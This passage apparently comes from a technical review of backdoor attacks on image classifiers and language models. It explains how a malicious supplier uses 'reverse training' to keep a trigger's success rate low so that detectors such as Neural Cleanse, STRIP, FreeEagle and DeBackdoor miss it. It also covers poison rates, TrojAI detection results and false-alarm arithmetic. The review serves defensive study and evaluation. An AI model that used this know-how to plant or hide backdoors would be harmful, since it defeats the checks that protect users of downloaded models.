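Nearly all these tests assume that the attacker wants the trigger to work every time. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, consider an attacker who deliberately makes it unreliable. The attacker is a malicious supplier who controls the training of a model and then hands it to the victim:

1. The supplier trains a clean model and implants an ordinary backdoor with a high ASR.
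2. The supplier continues training on triggered pictures, but now with their correct labels. This "reverse training" weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.
3. After each pass through the data, the supplier measures the ASR on separate pictures, and stops once it is above zero but below a chosen ceiling.

A defender who knew the trigger could use the same training to remove the backdoor, but the attacker stops the training early. Riaz and Yu write the ceiling as a symbol and give no number for it in their text. This is a serious omission because a trigger that works on 30% of pictures is a much greater threat than one that works on 1%.

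#### Why four detectors missed them

The experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and road signs, and four detectors that had all caught the original backdoors.

After reverse training, no small patch reliably produced the target class, so Neural Cleanse no longer flagged that class as an outlier. The weakened triggers stopped working when STRIP blended images strongly, and the prediction entropies of triggered and clean images overlapped.

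FreeEagle searches a model's internal representations for one class that representations of the other classes are drawn towards. On CIFAR-10, it flags models that score above 1. The original backdoored model scored 2.51 and the weakened one 0.22.

A trigger that mostly fails also gives DeBackdoor's search little to find, as its continuous ASR (cASR) shows:

| Dataset | Clean model | Ordinary backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
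| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 32% | 100% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 91% | 16% |
| Road signs | 10% | 99% | 15% |

Whether DeBackdoor flags a model depends heavily on the threshold. Riaz and Yu count the ordinary CIFAR-10 backdoor, which scored 91%, as caught, but it would also have escaped at Popovic and colleagues' 95% threshold. Riaz and Yu count a weakened WaNet model for road signs as missed, but one class scores 95.25% in their class-by-class results for that attack. DeBackdoor would therefore have flagged the model at the 95% threshold, although for the wrong class.

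Defenders may also be able to detect the weakened models by looking for a class with an unusually low score. In the tests with fixed patches on CIFAR-10, the true target class had the lowest score of all ten, both for a white square and for a QR code. Reverse training teaches the model not to output the target class when the patch is present, which may make that class unusually hard to reach. The pattern was less clear when the patch could move.

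#### What the attacker gives up

A weakened backdoor, unlike an ordinary one, requires the attacker to find pictures on which it works. Riaz and Yu assume that the supplier keeps a copy of the model, tries many triggered pictures on it and submits only the successful ones. If the trigger worked on 5% of pictures, for example, the supplier would need 20 attempts on average, which is easy on a private computer. But this works only if the attacker can choose the exact picture the victim's model receives. Someone who puts a sticker on a real sign can't control the angle or the light, and in this example would fail 19 times out of 20.

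The supplier can also adjust a picture with gradients. Triggered pictures that had failed on the weakened model needed about two steps to reach the target class, while ordinary pictures on a clean model needed about 30. Riaz and Yu take this as evidence that part of the backdoor remains. It probably does, but their comparison changes both the model and the pictures. Triggered pictures on the clean model would have been a better control, since the patch alone might bring some of them closer to the target class.

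An attacker with a copy of the model doesn't strictly need a backdoor at all, because 30 steps are also cheap. The advantage may be durability. Reducing the number of brightness levels and then blurring undid 80% of the gradient attacks but almost none of the backdoor ones. (The table gives 0.05 in a column of percentages, which could mean 0.05% or 5%.)

Reese and colleagues report mixed evidence from language models in TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoors. In a question-answering round, they ran the contest's detectors on models whose triggers mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, when the contest required more than 0.75. The median detector's area under the curve (AUC) fell by less than 0.05. In a later round, the four leading detectors had separated the original models perfectly, but on 12 models with weaker triggers the worst of the four did little better than chance. These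 models had fallen short of the contest's requirements without being deliberately weakened. A low ASR evidently doesn't always hide a backdoor, even if it hid the ones Riaz and Yu made.

A black-box attacker can't use reverse training, but can get a low attack success rate (ASR) by poisoning fewer images. However, the attacker has no copy of the victim's model to test which images the attack succeeds on. A surrogate model might help if the attack succeeds on the same images in both models.

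### How realistic the low-frequency tests are

Qiao and colleagues call their 5% poison rate "only 5%", and Liu and colleagues use the same rate. All the poisoned pictures get the same target label, so they pile up in one class. If the dataset has $K$ classes of equal size and the attacker picks pictures at random at poison rate $r$, the share of the target class with false labels is

$$\frac{r(K-1)}{1+r(K-1)}.$$

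With ten classes and a poisoning rate of 5%, 31% of the pictures in the target class are mislabelled. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of about 500 training pictures each, so at the same rate the attacker adds nearly 5,000 mislabelled pictures to one class, and they make up 91% of it. The attack could be detected without looking at the pictures, because that class would be more than ten times the size of any other.

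The next table shows LFBA's results alongside this calculation. The last column gives the number of pictures a person would have to pick at random from the target class to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false label. The road-sign figures are rougher than the others because those classes vary in size.

| Dataset and poison rate | LFBA's ASR | False labels in target class | Pictures to inspect |
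| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 99.88% | 31% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | above 86% | 4.3% | 69 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1% | about 20% | 0.9% | 335 |
| Road signs, 5% | 99.97% | 68% | 3 |
| Road signs, 0.1% | about 80% | 4.0% | 73 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 5% | 99.90% | 91% | 2 |

Nearly all the published results use a poisoning rate at which someone looking through the training images would find the attack within a few minutes. At a rate of 0.1%, the poisoned images are much harder to find by chance, but the trigger fails four times out of five on CIFAR-10. Road signs are the worrying case, because the trigger still usually works on them at that rate. Even so, a program that ranks images by how badly their labels fit would shorten the search, as Turner and colleagues showed with other triggers.

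A frog labelled "horse" is easy to spot, but false labels are harder to notice in CelebA, where the classes combine heavy make-up, a slightly open mouth and a smile, and people could reasonably disagree about those. Many developers also download large datasets without looking at them. The attack is realistic against these developers, but then it succeeds as much because nobody checked the data as because the trigger is faint.

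Of the defenses tested against LADDER, DBD is the closest to a label check. It keeps only images with credible labels, and it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero. A clean-label version of the attack would avoid this weakness.

The test images are also small, ranging from 28 by 28 to 64 by 64 pixels for LFBA and from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 for LADDER, while many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 by 224. Liu and colleagues' five datasets cover a broad range of subjects but not of image sizes, though they describe the datasets as covering "a remarkably broad scope of typical real-world scenarios".

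Larger pictures would make the trigger's waves harder to blur away, but the trigger would have to be larger too. If LADDER's CIFAR-10 trigger were spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, it would change each value by about 0.2 grey levels on average. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so rounding would erase almost all of it. Keeping the same change per pixel as on CIFAR-10 would require a trigger about seven times as large by the usual measure. It is an open question whether a search would still find one that models learn easily and detectors miss, which an experiment on ImageNet could answer.

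Independent reruns would also help, because the figures for LFBA and LADDER come from overlapping teams who also ran the rival attacks and the defences. The re-tests in *SoK* and *Low-ASR Backdoors* include neither attack. The code for both is public, so other researchers can check them. The most useful rerun would keep the victim's training fixed, lower the poison rate step by step and repeat each setting several times.

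### What TrojAI concluded about detection

TrojAI avoided one weakness of these studies because teams did not run the final tests on their own detectors. Teams submitted their detectors to evaluators, who ran them on models the teams had never seen. In their final report, Reese and colleagues conclude that detection is feasible but not simple.

Weight analysis looks for backdoors by checking a model's parameters for anomalies. It is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has similar models to learn from. Trigger inversion, the approach behind Neural Cleanse, takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful, especially on larger models.

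The detectors often learned features specific to one contest round. According to Reese and colleagues, many still worked well when the architecture or source dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of training passes and the characteristics of the trigger. Abad and colleagues found that defences were also highly sensitive to architecture and dataset. The results may differ because TrojAI's teams could tune their detectors on example models for each round, while the defences in *SoK* ran at default settings. A company that downloads a single model from a stranger is closer to the situation in *SoK*.

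Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of one team, although the benefit was less consistent on models held back for a final check. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, input filtering and monitoring during use, rather than rely on any single safeguard. This advice fits the evidence on low-frequency backdoors well, because filtering alone does little against them, and the false labels and the training process give defenders better opportunities.

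### When triggers are rare

With a false positive rate of 5%, false alarms outnumber real ones even when one picture in 100 carries a trigger, and a working service might receive only one in 10,000. Suppose a detector catches 90% of triggered pictures and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of a million pictures, 100 carry the trigger and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 clean pictures. The share of alarms that are real is

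$$\frac{90}{90+49{,}995} \approx 0.18\%,$$

or about one in 556. In a test set that was half triggered, the same detector would be right in about 95% of its alarms.

For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one clean picture in 11,000. Few published tests could measure a rate that low, since a test set of 10,000 clean pictures would produce only about one false alarm. A second detector with the same error rates, applied only to flagged pictures, would raise the share of real alarms to about 3% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably wouldn't be, because an unusual but clean picture may well set off both detectors.

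The usefulness of such a detector depends on how much work each alarm creates. If a person must review every flagged picture, finding 90 attacks takes 50,000 reviews. A 5% false positive rate may be acceptable if the service can instead pass flagged pictures to a second classifier trained on different data.
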